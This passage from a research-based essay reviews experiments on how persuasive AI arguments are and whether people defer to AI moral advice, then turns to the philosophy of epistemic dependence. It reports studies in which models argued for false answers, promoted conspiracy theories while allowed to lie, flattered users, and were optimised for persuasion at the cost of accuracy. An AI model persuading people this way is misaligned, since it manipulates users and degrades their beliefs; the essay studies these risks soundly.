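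Jones and colleagues found that being right gave the AI a smaller and less dependable advantage. When the AI disagreed with participants and its record gave no clue to whether it was right, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Almost all of the difference came from people who had been confident. In the team's statistical model, the advantage was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for those who were 90% sure. High confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right, but made less difference when they were wrong. That may be because a confident person who is right usually knows something that contradicts the AI's argument, whereas someone who is guessing has nothing to check it against.

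The advantage disappeared when the AI announced its answer in one line without arguing. So something in the exchange of arguments helped the students, since seeing the right answer wasn't enough. This fits Cooper and colleagues' view that people can judge arguments better than conclusions.

One reason to doubt that it would help as much in philosophy is that some of the false answers in the quiz were almost impossible to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to work out on which day it was half as big as on day 10. GPT-4.5 had instructions to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, and it conceded in 54% of the conversations. Philosophical mistakes are seldom that hard to defend. If Epicurus was wrong about death, able people have still defended him for two thousand years without contradicting themselves.

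The other reason, which Jones and colleagues raise, is that the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked. Models may argue better for their own opinions than for opinions they are told to defend. On a physics question, we would expect the same result under either explanation. In ethics, if models do argue better for their own opinions, the advantage would go to whichever theory the model favours, and this would be a bias unless that theory happened to be correct. However, the human advisers in the fourth experiment argued for true answers just as successfully when they had originally got the question wrong, so sincerity can't fully explain the advantage of true answers when people argue for them.

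### What makes the arguments persuasive

The largest study of what makes AI arguments persuasive is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

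Talking to the newest version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Giving the model personal information about the user, a common worry, added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power, another common worry, added an estimated 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

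Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions. The most persuasive set told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and it was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the study.

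The same changes tended to make the claims less accurate. The team's automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the user's mind, and had the AI send the most promising of at least 12 candidates. Approval training carries a similar danger, though this method rewarded persuasion openly. On publicly available models, using the reward model raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combination the researchers could find would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, using 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30% were inaccurate.

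The evidence is mostly against the idea that the models persuaded people by making things up. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade people more. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of having to produce many facts quickly and running out of accurate ones, and readers did not penalise them.

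This study measured the accuracy of what the AI said, not whether people's opinions became more accurate. Political opinions, such as how high taxes should be, resemble philosophical ones in that nobody has known correct answers to check them against.

### Easy reading or many claims?

An older explanation for why polished text convinces people is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge easily processed claims as truer. For instance, a trivia statement seems more likely to be true if you have seen it before, or if it appears in a colour that stands out from the background. Language models write grammatical, well-organised prose on any subject, so fluency is an obvious possible reason their arguments persuade people.

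By the usual readability formulas, though, the AI's messages in the quiz study were harder to read than the humans'. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's messages averaged 70 words at roughly an eighth-grade reading level, while the humans' averaged 14 words at a level between third and fourth grade. But these formulas only count things like word and sentence length, so they rate a short fragment as easy even when its meaning is unclear. Jones and colleagues' one-line hints, which simply stated an answer, are a better test of whether being easy to read makes a message persuasive. The hints were very easy to read, but in the third experiment they persuaded 17% of students, while conversations persuaded 42%.

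In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people in Britain write paragraphs about their political opinions. A model then produced a version from each writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, which the writer could edit. In the main study, writers changed only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. The AI-assisted paragraphs also made the writers seem more confident, which the writers generally liked, and more extreme in their opinions, which most of them said they didn't want.

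The team then tested whether any of this affected what readers did. In one experiment, 802 readers each had 20 pence to divide between themselves and the author of a paragraph. Whatever they gave the author would triple, and the author could return some of it, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no detectable advantage where the change was small.

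Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the changes in perception cause the extra persuasion. That is plausible, but the AI changed perceptions most when the human paragraph was weak, so a large advantage may partly reflect how weak that paragraph was. A philosopher who has a model polish a paper may therefore gain little persuasiveness if the paper is already well argued, but could gain a lot if it is muddled.

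Together, the results favour the number of claims over ease of reading as the main explanation. They don't rule out ease of reading, because none of these teams varied only that while keeping an argument's content fixed. Confidence seems to play a smaller part. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more than people did, and this accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly eight-point lead. DeepSeek used them even more but was less persuasive overall, so sounding certain isn't enough to make a model more persuasive.

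Flattery may also help. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, the odds that the AI would win someone over were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered them, after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade. Flattery isn't necessary, since GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still beat the human advisers.

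Need for cognition, meaning how much a person likes to think hard, was the reader trait that best predicted resistance to persuasion. Students one standard deviation higher on this scale were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly but were no harder to persuade. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so we can't infer much about how professional philosophers would respond.

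The density of factual claims could work differently in philosophy, where facts settle less. In an essay on whether death is bad, a model can easily add that Epicurus taught in a garden in Athens and that Lucretius put Epicurus's ideas into verse. Both claims are true, but neither bears on the question. If readers respond to the quantity of information, such details would make the essay more persuasive without improving its argument, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

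### When AI persuasion corrected people

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, replying to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

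Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. In the first of the two experiments, as originally reported, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later the effect had not noticeably faded. The conversations also worked, though less well, on people who called the theory highly important to them, and they slightly reduced belief in theories that hadn't been discussed. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy psychological needs, and that facts could therefore do little to change them.

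The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had told the journal that their published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as described in the manuscript. They released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the two main findings are unchanged. Belief dropped by about 20%, and the drop persisted for two months.

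Follow-up work supports the result. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to beliefs that often go with prejudice. This report, published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the original effect mainly to the factual content of the AI's replies. So these people seem to have changed their minds because of evidence, and their beliefs became more accurate.

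In all of these conversations, however, the researchers had instructed the AI to argue against a conspiracy theory, so successful persuasion was bound to look like a gain in accuracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the team found no consistent advantage for arguing the true side. People who talked to the model promoting the theory rated that model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people who talked to the one debunking it.

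Other results favored the truth. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Debunking also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the theory had little effect on them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

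That instruction works because arguing for a false conspiracy theory usually requires false facts. Someone can argue for a false moral theory without them. For example, they could combine accurate claims about economics and history with one mistaken premise about what makes an obligation binding, and conclude that people owe nothing to future generations. The instruction wouldn't prevent that argument unless the model could already identify the premise as false.

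### From quizzes and politics to philosophy

None of the studies above used philosophical questions. The closest were the four logic puzzles in Jones and colleagues' quiz and the political propositions that depend partly on values, such as whether the government should make vaccination compulsory. Other researchers' experiments on moral advice come closer. Jones and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other scientific and reasoning questions, but say it isn't clear how well the findings would hold for politics and ethics, where people often have strong views tied to their identity.

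The lack of feedback is the best reason to expect the problem to be worse in philosophy. In the quiz, people stopped relying on a bad adviser only when the researchers showed them the correct answers. Students in the no-feedback groups followed a model that was always wrong as readily as any other. A person who discusses ethics with an AI for years is in the same position, because she never sees the correct answers.

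In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade the more confident they were in their initial views. Someone who is certain that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others probably won't abandon that view after a minute or two of conversation, which is how long the students' discussions lasted on average. But even when students in the quiz were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. A firm moral view can therefore keep a reader from being persuaded by bad arguments against it, but also by good ones that would have corrected a mistake.

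People also have no firm view on many philosophical questions. Few readers have considered, for example, whether one infinite amount of well-being can be larger than another. On such questions they resemble the unsure students, about nine in ten of whom adopted the AI's answer when they got no feedback. The share would probably be lower for philosophy, because students have good reason to think that an AI knows physics, and readers may be less willing to assume that it knows ethics.

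Philosophy offers readers partial feedback. A reader can find that the AI has misquoted Epicurus, or that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and then trust it less on points she can't check. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed. In the paid quiz, people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They may just have been harder to persuade in general, but there was no such difference with human persuaders. Jones and colleagues' students, who had no money at stake, often resisted the AI's false claims on the early questions. Unless they had seen the answers, those who resisted then followed the AI on the last question as readily as everyone else.

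## Do people weigh an AI's reasons or simply defer?

Someone who changes her mind after reading an AI's argument may have found its reasons good or just taken its word. The quiz and politics experiments mostly measured how far people's views moved, which doesn't show why they moved. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tried to find out why, using everyday moral problems.

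### The physicist and the friend

Landes and colleagues use two cases to explain the difference between deferring to someone and weighing their reasons. In the first, a prominent physicist tells you that matter has more than four states, including the Bose-Einstein condensate. You defer to her, believing the claim because she seems to know what she is talking about, although you have never checked it and probably couldn't. In the second, a friend with no special knowledge of bikes tells you not to buy the downhill mountain bike you want. He reminds you that you only need a bike for five flat, paved miles to work, and that this one would be slow, uncomfortable and expensive. You can see for yourself that he is right, and you could see it just as well if a known liar had made the point.

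Many changes of mind come partly from weighing reasons and partly from trusting the person who gives them. You might give up the bike both because of the commute and because your friend usually gives sensible advice. Philosophers call this partial deference, where someone's say-so counts as one reason among others. Some philosophers use "deference" only when the say-so overrides everything else, but Landes and colleagues use it whenever the say-so carries considerable weight.

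Psychologists similarly distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think about the merits of the case, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a text can also supply peripheral cues. A reader who thinks "this looks well reasoned, so it's probably right" is responding to the text without weighing its reasons.

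### Early results from trolley problems

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some of its answers argued briefly for the sacrifice and some against. Each of 1,851 Americans read one of these answers and then judged a dilemma of this kind. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path.

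Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% thought it right to push the stranger after reading advice in favour of the sacrifice, and 25% after reading advice against it. When the team attributed the same advice to an unnamed "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice may have had slightly less influence under ChatGPT's name, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Afterwards, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgment without any advice. Many of them must have been wrong, since their judgments depended heavily on which advice they got.

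These figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary reader. The analysis included only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and the adviser, and they had presumably paid more attention to the advice than the people left out. Nobody judged the case without advice, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show how much either answer changed people's judgments.

Everyone in that experiment read an argument, so they could have been weighing it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by giving some people only ChatGPT's one-sentence recommendation. The table shows how many of their 1,269 participants thought it was right to push the stranger.

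| Adviser named | Argument included | Advice was to push | Advice was not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas burdensome and welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision. Consistent with this, Ikeda (2024) reports in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* that people with a stronger fear of being wrong were more easily swayed by advice from both ChatGPT and experts. Their trust in AI was unrelated to how easily they were swayed.

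Krügel's team also suspects that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice when it came with an argument rated it 4.31 out of 6 for plausibility, compared with 3.79 among those who followed identical advice attributed to the moral advisor. But the comparison covers only people who followed the advice, and different kinds of people may have done so under each label, which weakens the evidence.

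### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Landes and colleagues chose problems that someone might take to a chatbot, unlike the bridge dilemma. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the altruistic one. In the first study, 189 British adults read advice on six such dilemmas and marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). The study attributed the advice either to "ChatGPT-4o" or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

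People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. Readers rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 57.6 to 51.1 on a 100-point scale, but his advice did not have a detectably larger effect than ChatGPT's. The data would also fit a difference of eight points between the two effects, in either direction.

The second study provides stronger evidence. Each of 490 people first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, the two that had shown the clearest effects in the first study. They then tried GPT-4o, presented as an experimental system called AdviceAI. It gave half of them useful advice and the other half nonsense. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to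 50, people rated the useful version 38 and the nonsensical one −33. Everyone then got the same sensible-looking advice on their original dilemma before answering it again.

Getting nonsense replies beforehand made almost no difference to how much the advice swayed people. In the team's statistical model, selfish advice moved people 17.6 points toward the selfish option whether the earlier replies had been useful or nonsense. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way after useful replies and 11 points after nonsense. Based on the confidence interval, the nonsense reduced the 24-point gap between the effects of the two kinds of advice by about five points at most.

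This goes further than Jones and colleagues' finding that students without feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong. Those students often couldn't tell that its answers were bad, whereas AdviceAI's users plainly could. The users may have judged the last reply on its merits, as you would your friend's point about the bike, or they may have gone along with it just because it looked competent.

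### Does it matter what the reasons are?

To decide between these explanations, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice from an AdviceAI that had behaved well throughout. One group read the original advice, with points such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read a blunt recommendation to "sell the laptop for more money", padded with a neutral retelling of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

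The blunt recommendation moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option. The original advice, which gave good reasons, moved them about 9.9 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points in the opposite direction, toward keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

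They conclude that people decide separately for each reply whether to defer. A reader checks only whether the reply contains an obvious mistake, not whether the AI has been reliable or its reasons are strong. If the reply seems good enough, she goes along with it. They compare this to using AI to write code that just needs to work.

If that is right, readers who check AI philosophy only for obvious mistakes will catch a claim that laptops are sentient, but they will almost always accept a fluent essay on Epicurus, even if its premises are flawed. Training models to win human approval may make such checks even less useful, since in Wen and colleagues' experiment it removed the contradictions that had revealed wrong answers.

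The participants gave a different account. They thought the advice with good reasons was better justified than the blunt recommendation, and said it had made them rethink more. They mostly denied that the AI had affected their answers at all, and rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change them.

### Other ways to explain the result

Good reasons may have added to the effect even though the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for their extra effect, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −1 to 7 points. An extra 7 points would have doubled the effect of the blunt recommendation. The result does count against the idea that people shift their views only when the AI gives them reasons.

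Even that depends on the blunt recommendation containing no reasons, but the advice was to sell "for more money", and the retelling ended with the $300 offer. Anyone can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200, and the longer advice mostly elaborated on that point. So readers may have supplied the reason themselves, and the recommendation may only have prompted them to take it more seriously, in which case they were weighing reasons. The same objection applies to the trolley experiments, because anyone who knows that five people will die already has the main reason for pushing the stranger.

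This explanation fits one experiment in which an argument did help. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer trolley-style dilemmas, most of them after hearing someone else's answers. Two of the groups heard a robotic voice, which they took for an AI, give answers that contradicted prevailing moral views. Adding a sentence or two of philosophical justification made people conform considerably more, by 0.8 standard deviations. People are less likely to think of a reason for a surprising answer themselves, so a stated reason should help more. But the justifications also used phrases such as "the principle of double effect", which may have impressed people who didn't know what it meant. The result should also be treated with caution because the paper's description of its conformity measure is hard to follow.

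The laptop result also has a less flattering explanation. Many people would like the extra $100 but feel that they shouldn't say so, and advice to take it gives them permission. The advice doesn't need good reasons to do this, though it may not work if it is absurd, like the advice based partly on mythical fortune-telling squirrels. The study of reasons used only selfish advice, so it can't rule this explanation out.

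Some people may also have changed their answers simply because they saw the question again. The study didn't test this, since nobody answered twice without advice in between. In the study of AdviceAI's record, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice did. If the two kinds of advice were equally strong, this difference would mean that answers drifted about four points toward selfishness regardless of the advice. That drift would be more than half the size of the shift after the blunt recommendation. But the difference may instead have arisen because people began nearer the altruistic end of the scale and had less room to move that way.

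How long people's views stay changed might help to show whether they weighed the AI's reasons or deferred to it. In the psychologists' theory, persuasion through peripheral cues tends to fade, and Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found were short-lived. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so for 53 participants, and that the shifts were, if anything, larger two weeks later. Either these people had taken in the chatbot's reasons, or deference lasts longer than the theory implies.

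Moving a slider also has no real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a real donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

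People seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. In 40% of cases, they wanted to consult the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. About 32% of the time, they chose one that appealed to their values and recommended the decision those values seemed to favour. So people may want an adviser who reasons as they do but will still challenge them, though Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the challenge changed anyone's mind.

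These experiments can reasonably be interpreted as showing that people defer to an AI one reply at a time, but they don't establish it. There is better support for a narrower finding that, on familiar dilemmas, a recommendation without a stated argument can have much of the effect of one with an argument, and people don't notice how much it affects them. Whether it could ever be reasonable to rely on an AI in this way is a separate question.

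### Better than an ethicist?

Deferring to AI moral advice might do less harm if the advice were reliably better than what people could get elsewhere, and some studies seem to suggest that it is. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance.

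*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a similar comparison that included a panel of academics and clergy. Participants overall preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57% of direct comparisons when the source was hidden. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 experts were asked to make these comparisons, too few to distinguish the result from an even split.

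These ratings measure perceived expertise. A dilemma about a broken promise has no established answer to check them against, so a rating of "correct" means only that the advice seemed correct to the rater. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of such ratings over Appiah.

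Ratings also depend on more than the quality of the reasoning. In Landes and colleagues' first study, the same model wrote all the advice, but people scored the altruistic advice 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39. A gap that large suggests raters were partly judging the conclusion, though selfish advice may really be worse. The source matters too. When Meincke and colleagues told people which advice came from the AI, the share who found it more useful than Appiah's fell from 53.7% to 46.8%, although the texts were the same.

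Style is harder to remove. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that people who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke's team gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, which should have made the styles more alike, but they acknowledge that participants were still judging the advice and its delivery together.

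### What a study of philosophical questions would need

Researchers don't yet appear to have tested deference to AI on abstract philosophical questions, such as whether death is bad for the person who dies. Venerina's trolley dilemmas, with their brief appeals to ethical principles, are among the closest substitutes. The laptop experiments suggest how to design a better test.

Readers would first give their own view of Epicurus's conclusion. Some would then answer again without any advice, to measure how much views change without it. Others would see only the AI's recommendation, only its argument, or both, and the AI would support Epicurus for half of them and oppose him for the rest. Some of the arguments should contain a serious flaw that is easy to miss, because an absurd claim, such as that laptops are sentient, tests only whether people notice nonsense. Philosophers would have to grade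 the arguments beforehand without knowing which were meant to be flawed, and the researchers would have to match the texts for length and style.

The most informative step would be to tell some readers, after they had changed their minds, that a coin toss had decided which side the AI took. That removes most of the reason to defer but leaves the argument as good as it was. Other readers would hear about the woman whose friends betray her without her finding out, which challenges Epicurus's first premise but has nothing to do with the AI. Readers who had deferred should respond more to the coin toss, and those who had weighed the argument should respond more to the betrayed woman. People often keep a belief after losing their original grounds for it, so another group would have to answer again after hearing neither.

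Such a study would need more than 800 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of about three points, which is all that good reasons seemed to add to the effect of a bare recommendation in the laptop study. That study had about 220 people in each group.

The two main explanations predict different results. Most people have no obvious reasons to supply on a question such as how to compare infinite amounts of well-being. If readers of the laptop advice were supplying their own reasons, a recommendation without reasons should sway them very little on this question. If they were deferring, it should sway them at least as much as the laptop advice did.

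## When is it reasonable to depend on an AI's thinking?

If the people who read the laptop advice were deferring to the AI, they weren't necessarily unreasonable. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburetor needed rebuilding. People are epistemically dependent when they base a belief on someone else's thinking that they haven't checked and often couldn't. Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be rational, and that refusing to depend on anyone would often be irrational.

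### Why people depend on experts

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that his irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient can't interpret the evidence about his heart, but he has good evidence about the cardiologist, such as her training and what other doctors think of her. As Hardwig puts it, he has good reasons to believe that she has good reasons to believe the heartbeat is harmless. His reasons add nothing to the medical evidence, so the chain of trust must eventually reach someone who has that evidence.

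Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists don't try to check everything themselves. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured about 300,000 photographed events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's view if the expert is biased or dishonest. He concedes that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend judgment or pick a view on grounds that aren't rational. Experts disagree about most of philosophy, including whether death is bad for the dead, so his defence of deference gives little support to deferring in philosophy.

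Hardwig calls people experts because they have carried out long, systematic inquiry, whether or not their conclusions are true. This definition is easy to apply in philosophy, where we can find out who has studied a question for twenty years but not who is right about it. But long study makes someone a better guide only if it brings people closer to the truth. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) takes the view that research communities can answer big questions despite disagreement, but that any individual philosopher is unlikely to be right about them. If philosophers split evenly among four incompatible theories, at most a quarter of them are right, and an AI that is no better at philosophy than they are deserves no more trust than they do.

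### What a reader can check about an AI

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He thought the best evidence might be a track record. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who can't follow the calculations, but no comparable observation will show whether an AI's conclusions about death were right.

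Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that someone who judges some moral questions well could test an adviser on those and then trust it on others. For example, a reader with sound views about promises might find that an AI reasons well about them, and then follow its advice about animals. This test assumes that skill with promises carries over to animals. A model that has simply picked up the reader's opinions would also pass.

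Accountability is another reason to trust people whose work we can't check. A cardiologist who gives reckless advice may lose her licence, and a physicist who invents data may lose his career. A model faces no such penalty. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but customers rarely leave over a false premise in an argument about death, because they are unlikely to notice the error.

The developer may also have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI companies have a commercial interest in some philosophical questions, such as whether their models can be wronged. That doesn't show they have slanted any answers, but readers have more reason to be careful with those questions than with questions about Epicurus.

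Goldman also thought that novices could learn something by watching experts argue. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since practice at debating produces them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, whether or not a good one exists.

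### When many AIs agree

A reader who can't judge one model might ask several and see whether they agree, but this doesn't always help. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so hearing from a thousand of them tells you no more than hearing from the guru.

Suppose you are 50% confident in a claim, and an adviser who endorses 70% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones endorses it. You should become 70% confident, because the endorsement is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true. If a second adviser with the same record agrees independently, you multiply the odds by 7/3 again, which brings you to about 84%. But if the second adviser just repeats 80% of the first one's endorsements, and is as likely to repeat a false one as a true one, the second endorsement gives you no new evidence and you should stay at 70%.

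Most real cases fall in between. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate something, such as the probability that a theory is true, and their errors have the same variance *v* and the same correlation *c* with one another. Here *c* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the error in their average is

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

For independent advisers it would be just *v*/*n*. The group is therefore worth as much as

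*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent advisers.

| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers count as | 100 advisers count as | Limit, however many you ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the answers of 100 advisers have a correlation of 0.5, the last 90 advisers add almost nothing. Asking one model the same question a hundred times is probably worse, because every answer comes from the same training.

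Different models also make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A reader therefore shouldn't treat different models as independent advisers, though the 60% isn't a value for *c*.

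Researchers know much less about how far models share errors (*c*) on philosophical questions. They can count how often models give the same verdict on Epicurus, but without an answer key they can't tell which shared verdicts are wrong. There is reason to expect *c* to be high, because developers train their models on much of the same text and then on similar kinds of human approval. Agreement would mean more if the second model had looked for objections to the first one's argument and found no good ones. Goldman makes the same point about people. An expert's agreement means more if they checked their colleague's reasons, because they could have caught a mistake.

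### The case against moral deference

Howell's paper describes an imaginary app called Google Morals that answers any moral question a user types in. Most people don't mind depending on Google Maps to find a restaurant, but many would feel uneasy depending on Google Morals to learn whether eating steak is wrong, even if they knew the app was reliable.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes a woman named Eleanor who has always enjoyed meat but comes to believe that eating it is wrong, purely because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why something is true consists of being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor couldn't work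 out whether her friend's verdict also applies to oysters, which may not feel pain.

Howell thinks this leaves something out. His character Ursula can't follow complicated moral explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it, and she seems admirable. Another character, Urkel, has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, then works out the rest from its answers. Urkel can explain his conclusions as well as anyone, but he still seems to be missing something.

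Howell answers that Urkel lacks virtue. A generous person believes she should give, wants to give and feels good about giving, and each of these strengthens the others. An app can supply the belief, but probably not the desire or the feeling. A man could learn from it that strangers' needs matter as much as his own and still not care about strangers.

This is a criticism of the person, and it doesn't imply that deferring is wrong. Howell grants that people who can't easily find out a moral truth for themselves may almost always do best to defer, since otherwise they may act wrongly. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, likewise defends the view that relying on others' moral testimony is regrettable in one respect. That view is compatible with such reliance being right overall.

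How much people lose by deferring also depends on what they ask. Howell sees little problem with deferring about the facts behind a moral question, such as whether lobsters feel pain. He is somewhat more troubled by a person who asks a priest which of her own values should take priority when honesty conflicts with honouring her parents. Urkel's case troubles him most, because Urkel gets the values themselves from the app.

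### How defenders of moral testimony reply
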